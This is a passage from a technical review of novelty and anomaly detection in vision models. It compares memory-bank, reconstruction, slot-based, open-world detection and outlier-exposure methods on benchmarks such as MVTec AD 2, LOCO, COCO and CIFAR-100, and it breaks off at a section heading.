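MVTec AD 2 tests the same weakness in factories. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) because the leading methods on the older benchmarks often differed by less than one percentage point. It has more than 8,000 pictures across eight scenarios, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. The software company MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret and scores submissions on its server.

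The table shows results on the secret part, collected by Liang and Osorio Rivera. AU-PRO, where higher is better, measures how much of each defective region a method marks, averaged over thresholds that wrongly mark at most 5% of normal pixels.

| Method | Picture size | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (memory bank) | 256 × 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| PatchCore (memory bank) | 512 × 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% |
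| EfficientAD-S (student–teacher) | 256 × 256 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| EfficientAD-S (student–teacher) | 512 × 512 | 40.0% | About 25% |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 × 392 | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 × 392 | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Image size matters as much as the method here, because shrinking an image can erase a small defect. PatchCore has the highest scores, but it used larger images than INP-Former, so the table doesn't establish that memory banks are better. Changes in lighting reduced EfficientAD's performance the most.

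Heckler-Kram and colleagues reported that every method they tested stayed below 60% average AU-PRO. *RoBiS* (2025) soon reached 67.3% under familiar lighting and 59.7% under mixed lighting. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes RoBiS and ISVL, the two strongest entries in a 2025 competition on this data set, as largely based on INP-Former. SuperADD is a memory bank that uses features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It divides each picture into large overlapping sections and stores versions of the normal pictures at different brightnesses.

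Roming and colleagues compared the methods by F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are marked. SuperADD scored 57.4% under familiar lighting and 54.4% under mixed lighting, compared with 53.8% and 51.4% for ISVL. The original PatchCore scored only 3.7% and 3.4%. A poor threshold probably explains much of this, since F1 depends on a single threshold, while AU-PRO, on which PatchCore does respectably, averages over many. Local comparison with a memory can therefore match or beat reconstruction even on the harder data, but the encoder, the resolution and the threshold matter at least as much as the choice between the two approaches.

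Both approaches miss small defects. Liang and Osorio Rivera found that INP-Former caught only 63.6% of the 250 smallest defects in MVTec AD when they set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of flawless pictures. Its scores generally rose with the size of the defect, although they had expected it to struggle with large defects, which leave less normal material for forming prototypes. SuperADD often missed thin scratches and single hairs. Its F1 was zero on the public test pictures of cans, where people can barely see the defects.

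### Normal parts in the wrong arrangement

A scratch is unusual wherever it appears, but an elephant with wings is harder to detect once the training data include birds, because every part is familiar and only the combination is new. The MVTec LOCO data set tests for this directly. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) explains that the data set separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones, which break a rule about the scene, as when an object is missing or misplaced. It covers five kinds of product and, according to *MIAD* (2022), 89 types of defect, with 1,772 normal pictures for training and 575 normal and 993 anomalous pictures for testing.

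One of the products is a bottle of juice with a fruit on its label. If a bottle of banana juice has a cherry label, the juice matches other banana juice and the label matches other cherry labels. PatchCore finds the closest match for each patch separately, so if every patch has an exact match in the bank, the score is zero however the patches are arranged. The same applies to a box that should hold one pushpin in each compartment but has two in one of them, because each pin looks normal and so does the space around it.

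Pretrained features weaken this argument somewhat. In a transformer, the features of each patch also depend on the rest of the picture, so a cherry label above banana juice may not match a stored cherry label exactly. But that difference need not be larger than the ordinary variation between labels. Roming and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness on MVTec AD 2, where SuperADD has difficulty detecting pieces broken off wall plugs and empty vials that should be full. They also note that dividing pictures into sections limits the model's access to the whole picture.

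Reconstruction can do better if the whole picture has to pass through a narrow code. A decoder that has learned that banana juice goes with a banana label may draw that label even when the bottle has a different one, and the mismatch produces an error. But a code narrow enough to enforce such rules also tends to lose the detail needed to find scratches. EfficientAD, the student–teacher method in the table above, therefore includes both an autoencoder that compresses the whole picture and a student that compares small regions. Rebuilding features at each location from detailed local information doesn't have the benefit of a narrow code, because the decoder can rebuild the juice and the label separately. A high score on MVTec AD is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect a broken rule.

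### Poor reconstruction and familiarity

Reconstruction meets the narrow test because it doesn't require any class feature to respond weakly. It also meets the broad test if its error is positive evidence of something new, which depends on the kind of error. Pomerleau had already described a close match between the input and its reconstruction as a sign that the input was "more familiar". By that reasoning, a poor match is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

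Liang and Osorio Rivera report a result that fits this description. They took an INP-Former model trained on Real-IAD and tested it on other data sets without further training. Its AUROC was 0.692 on MVTec AD and 0.515 on VisA, compared with 0.997 and 0.989 after training on those data sets. The model probably reconstructed flawless examples of the new products badly too, so their reconstruction errors were hard to tell from those of defective examples. If the error responded mainly to defects, changing the products should have lowered the AUROC much less.

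But an error can have two causes, and a single number doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a decoder has been trained only on ordinary elephants and always reconstructs the activations (3, 3, 2, 0) for ears, trunk, legs and wings. The surplus is the total activation that the picture has and the reconstruction lacks, and the shortfall is the total activation that the reconstruction has and the picture lacks.

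| Picture | Activations | Squared error | Surplus | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | (3, 3, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel animal | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Elephant half behind a wall | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Elephant with wings | (3, 3, 2, 3) | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The squared error flags the half-hidden elephant more strongly than the winged one. The surplus responds only to the wings, which is positive evidence of something new. The shortfall again measures the absence of familiar features. Most methods use a squared or cosine error, which discards the distinction between surplus and shortfall even though the reconstruction makes it available. Pomerleau suggested in 1992 that the location and shape of novel features could help identify what is unusual in an input, and that a vehicle might recognise a fork in the road from the characteristic mistakes in its reconstruction.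 However, using the surplus alone would miss the novel animal in this example, because that animal has no features of its own.

In real pictures, whether a method accepts the half-hidden elephant also depends on the wall. A patch memory accepts it if the training pictures include similar walls, because each visible part of the elephant has a match and the method doesn't check for the trunk. SuperADD misses an empty vial because it doesn't check for missing parts either. A decoder that always reconstructs whole elephants would reject the picture. No method can always treat a missing part as a defect and also ignore parts that are merely hidden, unless it can detect that something is in front of them.

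Local comparison helps most when an image shows an elephant beside a novel animal. A patch memory scores each patch separately, so neither the elephant nor the background can lower the scores of the novel animal's patches. The largest patch distance will reveal an unfamiliar hide or head, but if the animal is a mammoth, most of its patches may match the elephant's.

A detector that examines patches separately also cannot tell which object a part belongs to. If the training data contain both elephants and birds, a patch of wing is familiar whether it grows from an elephant's back or belongs to a bird standing behind the elephant. To flag the first picture and accept the second, a detector would have to determine which object the wing is part of.

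## Can separating objects reveal a novel one beside a familiar one?

To tell whether a wing belongs to an elephant or to a bird behind it, a detector has to divide the picture into objects. Dietterich and Guyer end their study by suggesting that a detector learn to find generic "interesting image content" and then check whether each region it finds activates as many learned features as expected. A region that clearly contains something but activates few features may hold a novel object.

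The proposal requires locating each object without classifying it, then scoring that object alone. In the running example, the picture of an elephant beside a novel animal has a max logit of 14. If we cut out the two animals and score them separately, the elephant still gets 14, but the novel animal gets 4, which is below the threshold of 8.

Both steps can fail. If the first step finds 80% of novel objects and the second flags 80% of those, the detector catches only 64%. Scoring objects separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the second step wrongly flags 5% of known objects, and the errors are independent, about 34% of pictures with eight known objects will trigger a false alarm.

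### Finding objects without naming them

An ordinary object detector proposes boxes that might contain objects, then assigns a class to each. Its training pictures have boxes only around objects from the labelled classes. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) explains that a proposal network trained to separate labelled objects from everything else learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. If a training picture shows a cyclist passing an unlabelled traffic cone, the network is penalised for proposing a box around the cone, even though the box contains an object.

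The Object Localization Network (OLN) avoids this penalty by predicting how well a box fits an object instead of whether the box contains a labelled class. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* argues that a subtler bias remains because the network learns what a good fit looks like only from labelled objects. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, instead look for regions that are really background and train the proposal network to detect nothing there. The traffic cone should then avoid the penalty, as long as the method doesn't mistake it for background.

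*Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that first propose boxes around possible objects of any class, then label each box as a known class or "unknown". People can later name some of the unknown objects, which the system then learns as new classes. The usual benchmark introduces the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, in four groups of 20. It measures *unknown recall*, the share of unknown objects that the system finds.

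Weak class scores can show that a region is unfamiliar, but they are a poor guide to unknown objects because background has weak class scores too. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) measured this in Deformable DETR, a standard detector trained on all 80 COCO classes. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another, to compare the detector's highest class probabilities for known objects, unknown objects and background. The distribution for unknown objects was only 0.126 from the one for background but 0.405 from the one for known objects.

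To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues used the negative-aware norm (NAN), which Park and colleagues had developed for whole pictures. It divides the total strength of the activations by the number of features with a positive activation:

$$\lVert z\rVert_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\sum_j |z_j|}{\#\{j : z_j > 0\}}$$

Suppose a box around a novel animal activates the ears, trunk, legs and wings features at (0, 0, 2, 3), while a patch of grass activates them at (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1). If wings have no weight in the elephant logit, the logits are hard to tell apart, at 2 for the animal and 1.4 for the grass. Their NAN values, 2.5 and 0.25, are easier to separate because NAN is high when any feature responds strongly, whichever class it belongs to.

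In the real detector, NAN increased the distance between unknown objects and background from 0.126 to 0.195. But it also gave high values to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edges of the picture. The full method, NAN-SPOT, therefore feeds NAN, the class probability, and the size and position of the box into a small classifier that estimates *objectness*, the likelihood that the box holds any object. This raised the distance to 0.538. NAN-SPOT labels a box as a known object if its class probability is high, and as an unknown object if its class probability is low but its objectness is high.

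The table compares NAN-SPOT's unknown recall with that of three other methods built on the same detector. OW-DETR uses the network's attention to choose unlabelled regions and trains on them as if they were unknown objects. PROB fits one Gaussian to the representations of objects of every class. Hyp-OW chooses likely unknowns by their distance from known classes in a curved space. The last column counts how often each method labelled an unknown object in COCO-Open as a known class.

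| Method | COCO-Mixed | COCO-Open | LVIS | Unknowns labelled as known (COCO-Open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 3,755 |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% | 17.7% | 1,855 |
| Hyp-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% | 17.4% | 881 |
| NAN-SPOT | 48.1% | 39.2% | 18.1% | 308 |

Zhang and colleagues made COCO-Open by labelling the pictures in COCO-Mixed more thoroughly, raising the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. Recall fell for every method, probably because the original labels covered the more noticeable objects. The low values on LVIS are harder to interpret because its labels are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

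The 39.2% recall is an average over ten overlap thresholds, which require the predicted and true boxes to share between 50% and 95% of their combined area. A box that shares 72% passes five of the ten and earns half credit, so the figure doesn't mean that the best method missed the other 60.8% of objects entirely. It still misses many unknown objects or outlines them badly.

NAN-SPOT's recall is only slightly higher than PROB's, and its objectness classifier had extra information, since it trained on about 400 pictures in which people had marked unknown objects as well as known ones. Removing NAN lowered recall on COCO-Open from 39.2% to 37.4%, while removing the class probability lowered it to 34.7%, so the familiar signal still contributes more than the new one. The clearer improvements are that NAN-SPOT mistakes fewer unknown objects for known ones and trains faster. Its extra training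 takes about a minute, compared with at least 140 GPU-hours for each of the other methods.

For driving, Zhang and colleagues show a few chosen pictures from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. NAN-SPOT marked road barriers in two pictures and a small roadside structure in a third as unknown. OW-DETR missed barriers and reported a train that wasn't there. PROB's highest-scoring boxes left out clearly visible cars. Zhang and colleagues don't measure recall on CODA, so these pictures can't show how often a car would miss an obstacle.

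### How slots divide a picture

All these detectors learn from boxes that people have drawn. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced *slot attention*, which can learn to divide pictures without labels. A *slot* is a vector that the network assigns to one object or part of a scene.

An encoder first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location. The method then draws $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ at random from a single Gaussian. They all start from the same distribution, so none belongs to a particular class, and any slot can come to represent any object. The method next computes how well each location matches each slot and turns the matches into weights:

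$$m_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt D}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{m_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{m_{il}}}$$

Here $k$ and $q$ are learned linear functions that convert locations and slots into vectors of the same length, $D$. The weights for each location sum to one across the slots, so one slot can gain weight at a location only if others lose it. With two slots, if a patch of elephant hide has a match score of 2 with the first and 0 with the second, the first gets a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12.

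Each slot then collects a weighted average of the locations it has won, with $v$ another learned linear function:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}$$

A small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old slot to produce a new one, and the process repeats, usually three times. A slot that starts with a slightly larger share of the elephant's hide than the other slots becomes more like the elephant after each round, so its share grows. The procedure resembles *k-means* clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

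Locatello and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct its input by decoding each slot into a partial picture with a mask and combining the results. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the resulting groups of pixels matched the true objects with an adjusted Rand index of 98.8% (100% is perfect agreement). Photographs are harder, but a later method, DINOSAUR, made slots work on them by reconstructing features from the pretrained network DINO instead of pixels.

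Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetaSlot* that a fixed number of slots can split one object into several parts when the number of objects varies. This would cause false alarms in a detector that scores slots separately. If one slot represents the elephant's head and another its legs, the head has a logit of 2·3 + 2·3 = 12 but the legs have a logit of only 2, so an ordinary elephant would appear to contain something novel.

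One way to repair this is to merge pairs of slots whose attention maps overlap strongly, as in *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026). Merging during training raised the average overlap between true objects and their best-fitting predicted masks from 44.0% to 47.8% on PASCAL VOC and from 42.4% to 48.4% on MOVi-C, a set of artificial scenes.

Liu and colleagues instead compare each slot with a stored set of prototypes and keep only one slot per prototype before a second round of grouping. This could be risky for novelty detection, because if an elephant and a mammoth share a nearest prototype, the method will discard one of their slots and the other may end up describing both animals. Merging by location avoids that problem as long as the animals stand apart.

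### Known and novel objects in the same picture

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that a familiar object would hide a novel one, but they had no data on it. Yin, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *OpenSlot*, using one test set of pictures with only novel classes and another of pictures with both novel and known classes.

OpenSlot first trains DINOSAUR on pictures of the known classes and then freezes it. A shared classifier computes logits for each slot. The training labels name the classes in a picture but not their locations, so a matching procedure assigns each label to the slot that fits it best. At first, many labels went to slots that held background or nothing in particular. A second classifier therefore learns to recognise such slots, and the procedure heavily penalises matching labels to them.

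To score a new picture, OpenSlot computes the *energy score* of each slot,

$$S_j = \log \sum_k e^{\ell_{jk}}$$

where $\ell_{jk}$ is the logit of slot $j$ for class $k$, and adds up the results. A high total means that the picture looks familiar. The energy score is close to the max logit when one class is far ahead of the others.

The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on pictures with a single labelled class. The numbers after each data set are its known and novel classes.

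| Method | VOC (6/14), novel only | VOC (6/14), mixed | COCO (20/60), novel only | COCO (20/60), mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit, convolutional network | 63.5% | 55.9% | 76.3% | 67.8% |
| Max logit, vision transformer | 92.1% | 67.2% | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| OpenSlot, energy score | 93.2% | 71.3% | 91.6% | 74.9% |

Adding known objects lowered the vision transformer's AUROC on VOC by 25 percentage points, as Dietterich and Guyer had predicted. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a novel object often takes up less of a photograph when other objects are in it. Pasting the same novel object into pictures with and without a known one would isolate the effect.

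OpenSlot did better than the transformer on mixed pictures, but the separation into slots may not be the reason. When Yin and colleagues scored their slots by max logit instead of energy, the mixed AUROCs were 67.3% on VOC and 73.5% on COCO, almost the same as the 67.2% and 73.8% that the ordinary transformer reached with max logit. The single-label table has no result for the transformer with an energy score, so we can't tell from it whether slots help when both models use energy.

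The evidence for slots is stronger when the training pictures have several labels. One test treated the classes of PASCAL VOC as known and 60 other classes from COCO as novel. JointEnergy, which adds up an energy-like score for every class, reached an AUROC of 85.9% on pictures with only novel classes, but 47.9% on pictures with both known and novel classes, slightly worse than guessing. OpenSlot reached 84.4% on the pictures with only novel classes and 70.0% on the mixed ones.

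One pair of pictures suggests that familiar objects can hide a novel one from JointEnergy. It scored a picture with only known objects at 64.6 and one showing a person, an umbrella and a novel handbag at 64.0. The person and the umbrella contributed nearly all of the second score. OpenSlot scored the same pictures at 25.8 and 21.1, and the slot that held the handbag had the lowest score.

Adding up the slots still lets familiar objects compensate for a novel one. Yin and colleagues also tried adding only the slots that seemed to contain objects, about a third of the total, but this lowered the mixed AUROC on VOC from 71.3% to 67.0%. The most direct version of Dietterich and Guyer's proposal would flag a picture because of its single least familiar object, but neither rule does this. On mixed pictures, OpenSlot's FPR95 was 86.7% for VOC and 83.1% for COCO, so most of the novel objects still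 went undetected.

### Scoring unusual combinations

A picture can also be strange because its objects don't normally appear together. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a dog beside a shark in the ocean. Its method, OCO, applies one classifier to each of six slots and adds up the resulting logits, and it is trained so that the total predicts the picture's label. A *reconstruction loss* also requires the slots to reproduce the encoder's features, which keeps each slot tied to a distinct part of the picture.

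After training, OCO records the top class of each slot in a picture and counts the slots for each class, such as four for "dog" and two for "cat". It stores every combination of counts found in the training set, then sorts new pictures into three groups, each with its own score. Higher scores mean the picture looks more normal.

- In a *single pattern*, all the slots name the same class. The score is $P \cdot p_{\max}$, where $P$ is the top probability for the whole picture and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability that any slot gives to any class.
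- In a *typical pattern*, the slots name several classes in a combination that occurred in training. OCO pairs the most probable class with each of the others and averages a belief score over the pairs.
- In an *atypical pattern*, the combination never occurred in training. The score is simply $p_{\max}$.

If the two classes in a typical pair have highest slot probabilities $a$ and $b$, the belief score is

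$$ab + a(1-b) + (1-a)b = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

which would be the probability that at least one of the classes is present if they were independent.

These groups differ between known and novel pictures. With 200 ImageNet classes as known, 54.9% of known pictures had typical patterns, while 67.9% of novel pictures from iNaturalist had atypical ones. But the patterns often don't match the objects in the picture. The classifier has no class for background, so it assigns every slot a known class. In one known picture of a kelpie, a breed of dog, it labeled background slots "slug" and "stick insect". In a picture of a stingray, it labeled human arms "basset". An atypical pattern is therefore an unusual mixture of resemblances to known classes, and a single novel object can produce one. Because OCO compares exact counts, a change in one slot's label can also make a pattern atypical.

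Dai and colleagues tested OCO with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and five collections of novel pictures. With DINOv2 features, OCO's mean AUROC was 87.75%, compared with 87.04% for OODD, the strongest competitor, and 81.29% for the max logit. OODD uses information that the other methods lack, because it collects likely novelties from the test pictures as it runs. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD collection, OODD scored 76.22%, OCO 72.13% and the max logit 64.53%.

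OCO's advantage over the max logit was largest on Textures, where OCO reached 94.36% and the max logit 80.09%. Textures accounts for about 44% of the total improvement across the five collections, but its pictures show surface patterns, so recognising combinations of objects can hardly explain the gain there.

An ablation on the 200-class version shows which parts of the method matter:

| Reconstruction loss | Co-occurrence score | AUROC | FPR95 |
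|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90.76% | 35.99% |
| No | Yes | 89.43% | 41.77% |
| Yes | No | 92.77% | 30.70% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.69% | 28.23% |

The reconstruction loss raised AUROC by 2.01 percentage points, and the co-occurrence score then added 0.92, so about two thirds of the improvement came from learning better slots rather than from scoring combinations. Without the reconstruction loss, the co-occurrence score made detection worse, which Dai and colleagues attribute to slots that no longer isolated objects. Performance peaked at six slots and dropped sharply with more, when slots started to split objects into parts.

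The formulas also limit how much an unseen combination can lower the score. Suppose the slots name two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The score is 1 − 0.4·0.7 = 0.72 if training included the combination and 0.6 if it did not. If both probabilities are 0.95, the scores are 0.9975 and 0.95, so the penalty for an unseen combination shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.05. When every slot names the same class, with $P$ and $p_{\max}$ both at 0.95, the score is only 0.90. OCO would therefore rate a clear picture of two familiar objects that never appear together as more normal than a clear picture of one familiar object.

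This is unfortunate, because an unseen combination is one of the few signals of novelty that doesn't depend on weak class features. The dog and the shark could both be known classes with strong responses, and their appearing together would be the evidence of novelty. Such a signal passes the narrow test and nearly passes the broad one. But OCO uses the combination only to choose a formula, and each formula then measures confidence in known classes. Scoring the rarity of the combination itself would make better use of it, provided the slots named the objects correctly. It might also help with logical anomalies in factory pictures, such as the cherry label on banana juice.

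### Segmenting first and encoding afterwards

Slots divide a picture after the encoder has processed it, so information about one object may already have mixed with information about its neighbours. The alternative is to cut the picture into objects before encoding it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that this is now the better approach because of segmentation models, which outline objects without naming them. The best known, Segment Anything (SAM), was trained on 11 million pictures. A smaller one, High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), was trained on only 151,000.

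The comparison used MOVi-E, a set of artificial scenes that each contain 11 to 23 scanned objects. The average overlap between each true object and its best-fitting mask was 29.9% for the best slot method, 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM. Only the slot method had trained on these scenes, but HQES and SAM had learned from example masks, while slot methods learn to group pixels without any. The comparison therefore measures practical usefulness more than the quality of the two ideas.

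Rubinstein and colleagues then built OCCAM, which covers everything outside a mask with grey, crops the image to the object and encodes the result separately. This keeps the background from influencing the representation. On ImageNet-D, where known objects appear against unusual backgrounds, classification was 78.5% accurate with HQES masks and 71.5% with masks from slots. *BackMix* (2025) addresses the same weakness during training by keeping the network from learning associations between objects and backgrounds.

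OCCAM's results depend on choosing the right mask, which Rubinstein and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They choose masks in two ways. One uses the correct label, which a real system wouldn't have, to measure what the masks could achieve. The other uses the uncertainty of a group of classifiers. For novelty detection, choosing the mask classified most confidently would be wrong, because it would favour the elephant over the unknown animal beside it. A novelty detector has to score every mask, including those that cover a shadow, half a tree or an elephant's ear. The researchers didn't test this, so better masks are promising but not yet evidence of better novelty detection.

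### Each object on its own

Scoring each region separately changes the outcome of only some test cases. The table assumes that a detector scores each region by its elephant logit and flags any picture with a region below 8.

| Picture | Regions | Logits | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | One animal | 14 | No |
| Ordinary elephant, badly divided | Head; legs | 12; 2 | Yes, wrongly |
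| Elephant half behind a wall | Visible part of the elephant | 4 | Yes, wrongly |
| Elephant with wings | One animal | 14 | No, wrongly |
| Elephant beside the novel animal | Two animals | 14; 4 | Yes |

Separating the objects lets the detector catch the novel animal beside the elephant. But the detector catches it because it activates few elephant features, so the method still relies on the absence of familiar features, even on the narrow reading. Objectness adds positive evidence that something is there, but not that it is new. Objectness can also depend on a broader kind of familiarity. PROB's Gaussian, for example, describes what labelled objects have in common, so PROB may miss a novel object that looks very unlike all of them.

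The half-hidden elephant still causes a false alarm, because cutting it out of the picture doesn't restore its head. The outlines show where the elephant's region meets the wall's. If a detector could also tell which of the two was in front, it could discount features missing along that border. None of the methods above does this.

Whether the winged elephant is flagged depends on how the picture is divided and which classes the network has. If the wings form their own region, a network without a bird class will give that region a low score and flag it, but the same rule would flag the legs of an ordinary elephant. If the network has a bird class, it may treat the wings as part of a bird. The picture is then labeled as an elephant and a bird, just like an ordinary photograph of an elephant with an egret on its back. OCO's counts can't distinguish these pictures because they record which classes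 appear but not how the regions are connected.

Segmentation that keeps the wings and the elephant together solves the ownership problem from the previous section. The winged region has activations of (3, 3, 2, 3), while an elephant with a bird behind it produces two separate regions, each normal for its class. The max logit still misses the winged elephant, but its distance from ordinary elephants, or a density model that has learned which features occur together, could flag it. Combining such a score with separate regions may be difficult. When Yin and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to their slots, the AUROC on mixed pictures was no better than guessing, at 50.1% on VOC and 50.7% on COCO.

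## Can training on outside data supply evidence of novelty?

*Outside data*, meaning pictures or words for things that are not known classes, can give a detector new features, which cutting a picture into objects doesn't do. If a network has also trained on birds, wings can activate some of its features, and a detector can flag a picture because it contains wings. Outside data also provides some information about $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, the part of Bayes' ratio that known data can't provide. How much this helps depends on how closely the outside data resembles the novelties that turn up later.

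### Eighty extra classes

Dietterich and Guyer used CIFAR-100 to test the effect of training on additional labelled classes. They randomly chose 10 classes as known and 10 as novel, and kept the other 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on only the known classes and another on the known and auxiliary classes. Over five repetitions, the average AUROC of the max logit was 0.757 with the known classes alone and 0.886 with the auxiliary classes added.

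The detector took the largest logit among the 10 known classes and ignored the 80 auxiliary ones, so a novel picture's strong resemblance to an auxiliary class didn't directly affect its score. Novel pictures activated fewer features than known ones, as they had without the extra classes. Mahalanobis distance, which uses every feature, reached only 0.588. The richer training made familiarity a much better signal, but the detector still relied on it.

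One reason may be that the features became more specialised. Dietterich and Guyer counted a feature as active on a picture if its activation exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations on known pictures. With 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known pictures, and none on fewer than 20%. With 90 classes, five features were active on at most 2% of the known pictures, though 20 were active on at least 70%. A feature that is active on few pictures is less likely to respond to the wrong object. The training loss may also have helped. Whenever the network trained on an auxiliary picture, the loss pushed the known classes' logits down relative to the correct one, so the network was trained to reject pictures from 80 outside classes. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

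The novel classes were also fairly similar to the auxiliary ones. CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five related classes, such as hamster, mouse, rabbit, shrew and squirrel. Because the auxiliary set contained 80 of the other 99 classes, it included on average about 3.2 of the four classes related to a novel class. Training on hamsters, mice and rabbits prepares a model well for squirrels, but it would probably help less with something unrelated to any auxiliary class.

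A detector could also use the auxiliary logits. Suppose an image of a squirrel produces a logit of 6 for the highest-scoring known class and 9 for "hamster", an auxiliary class. If the other logits are negligible, the known classes together receive a probability of $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 5%. The detector would then flag the squirrel because it looks like a hamster, even if a logit of 6 is normal for that known class.

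### Training a classifier to be unsure

Labelling 80 extra classes is expensive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a method that needs only unlabelled outside pictures. *Outlier exposure* adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

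The first term is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct class of a known picture. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is lowest when the network divides its probability equally among the $K$ known classes on an outside picture. If the known classes are elephant and horse, the second term for a picture of a bird, before weighting, is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99% to 1%.

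Training can make the network assign low confidence to birds in two ways. It can narrow the elephant and horse features so that birds no longer activate them, or it can add a wing feature that suppresses those features. Only the second gives positive evidence of novelty, but both lead to the same low top probability, so we can't tell from the score which one happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure significantly improved detection in image and language tasks, including for anomalies unlike those used in training. They also used it to reduce the tendency of generative models to assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their own training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that someone still has to scrape, curate or download outliers that differ from the training set.

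The choice of outliers matters a great deal. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative for finding factory defects in MVTec AD. A network can learn to tell a metal nut from a photograph of a beach without learning anything about scratches. The same study found that outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem when the normal data are highly diverse or the anomalies are very subtle.

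Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure, using a collection of outside pictures called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their collections of novel classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and reduced it by over 10% on pictures of known classes whose appearance had changed.

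Li and colleagues attribute the damage to training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a very wide range of inputs. An elephant in fog may look more like an outlier than like the clear elephants in the training set, so the network may give it a low-confidence prediction too. In a system used mostly on known objects in bad weather, this could do more harm than the improved detection does good.

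### A class for everything else

A classifier can instead have an extra output class for "none of these". Unlike outlier exposure, this lets the classifier respond directly to features of the outside data, because the extra class has its own weights. A high logit for this class is positive evidence of novelty, and it doesn't require the known classes to respond weakly.

Li and colleagues argue that an "everything else" class works only for outliers like those in its training set. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, and then tested it on the remaining classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble the training outliers, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

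The experiment was deliberately small, and a wider range of outsiders would surely have caught the hamsters. But it shows how the familiarity trap returns. The network treats a hamster as familiar because it resembles the familiar porcupines more than the cups and skyscrapers used as outsiders. Adding more outsiders makes it more likely that a novel object's closest match will be an outsider, but doesn't guarantee it.

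### Inventing the outliers

A program can generate outliers when nobody can collect suitable ones. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the representations of each known class and samples points from its sparse outer edge. It then trains the network to give these points a different energy score from real pictures. NPOS (2023) samples new points around known pictures whose nearest neighbours are relatively far away, without assuming Gaussians.

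Both methods assume that novelties lie just outside the known data. The detector's numerator for Bayes' ratio therefore comes from this assumption, not from new outside information. An artificial point in feature space can only combine activations of features that the encoder already has. Training on such points may tighten the network's boundary around elephants, but it can't show the network a feature the encoder lacks, such as a wing.

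The invented outliers made little difference when Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, compared these methods on the same type of network after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Over four collections of novel pictures, the average AUROC was 91.19% for VOS, 91.22% for NPOS and 91.54% for an ordinary energy score. The FPR95 was 41.3% for VOS, 37.9% for NPOS and 39.9% for the energy score.

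Other methods generate whole images. Dietterich and Guyer discuss one that creates artificial novelties near the centre of the feature space and trains the network to reject them. They think this strengthens detection by familiarity because it pushes the known classes further from the centre, where real novelties tend to fall.

### Recovering the scores of novel items

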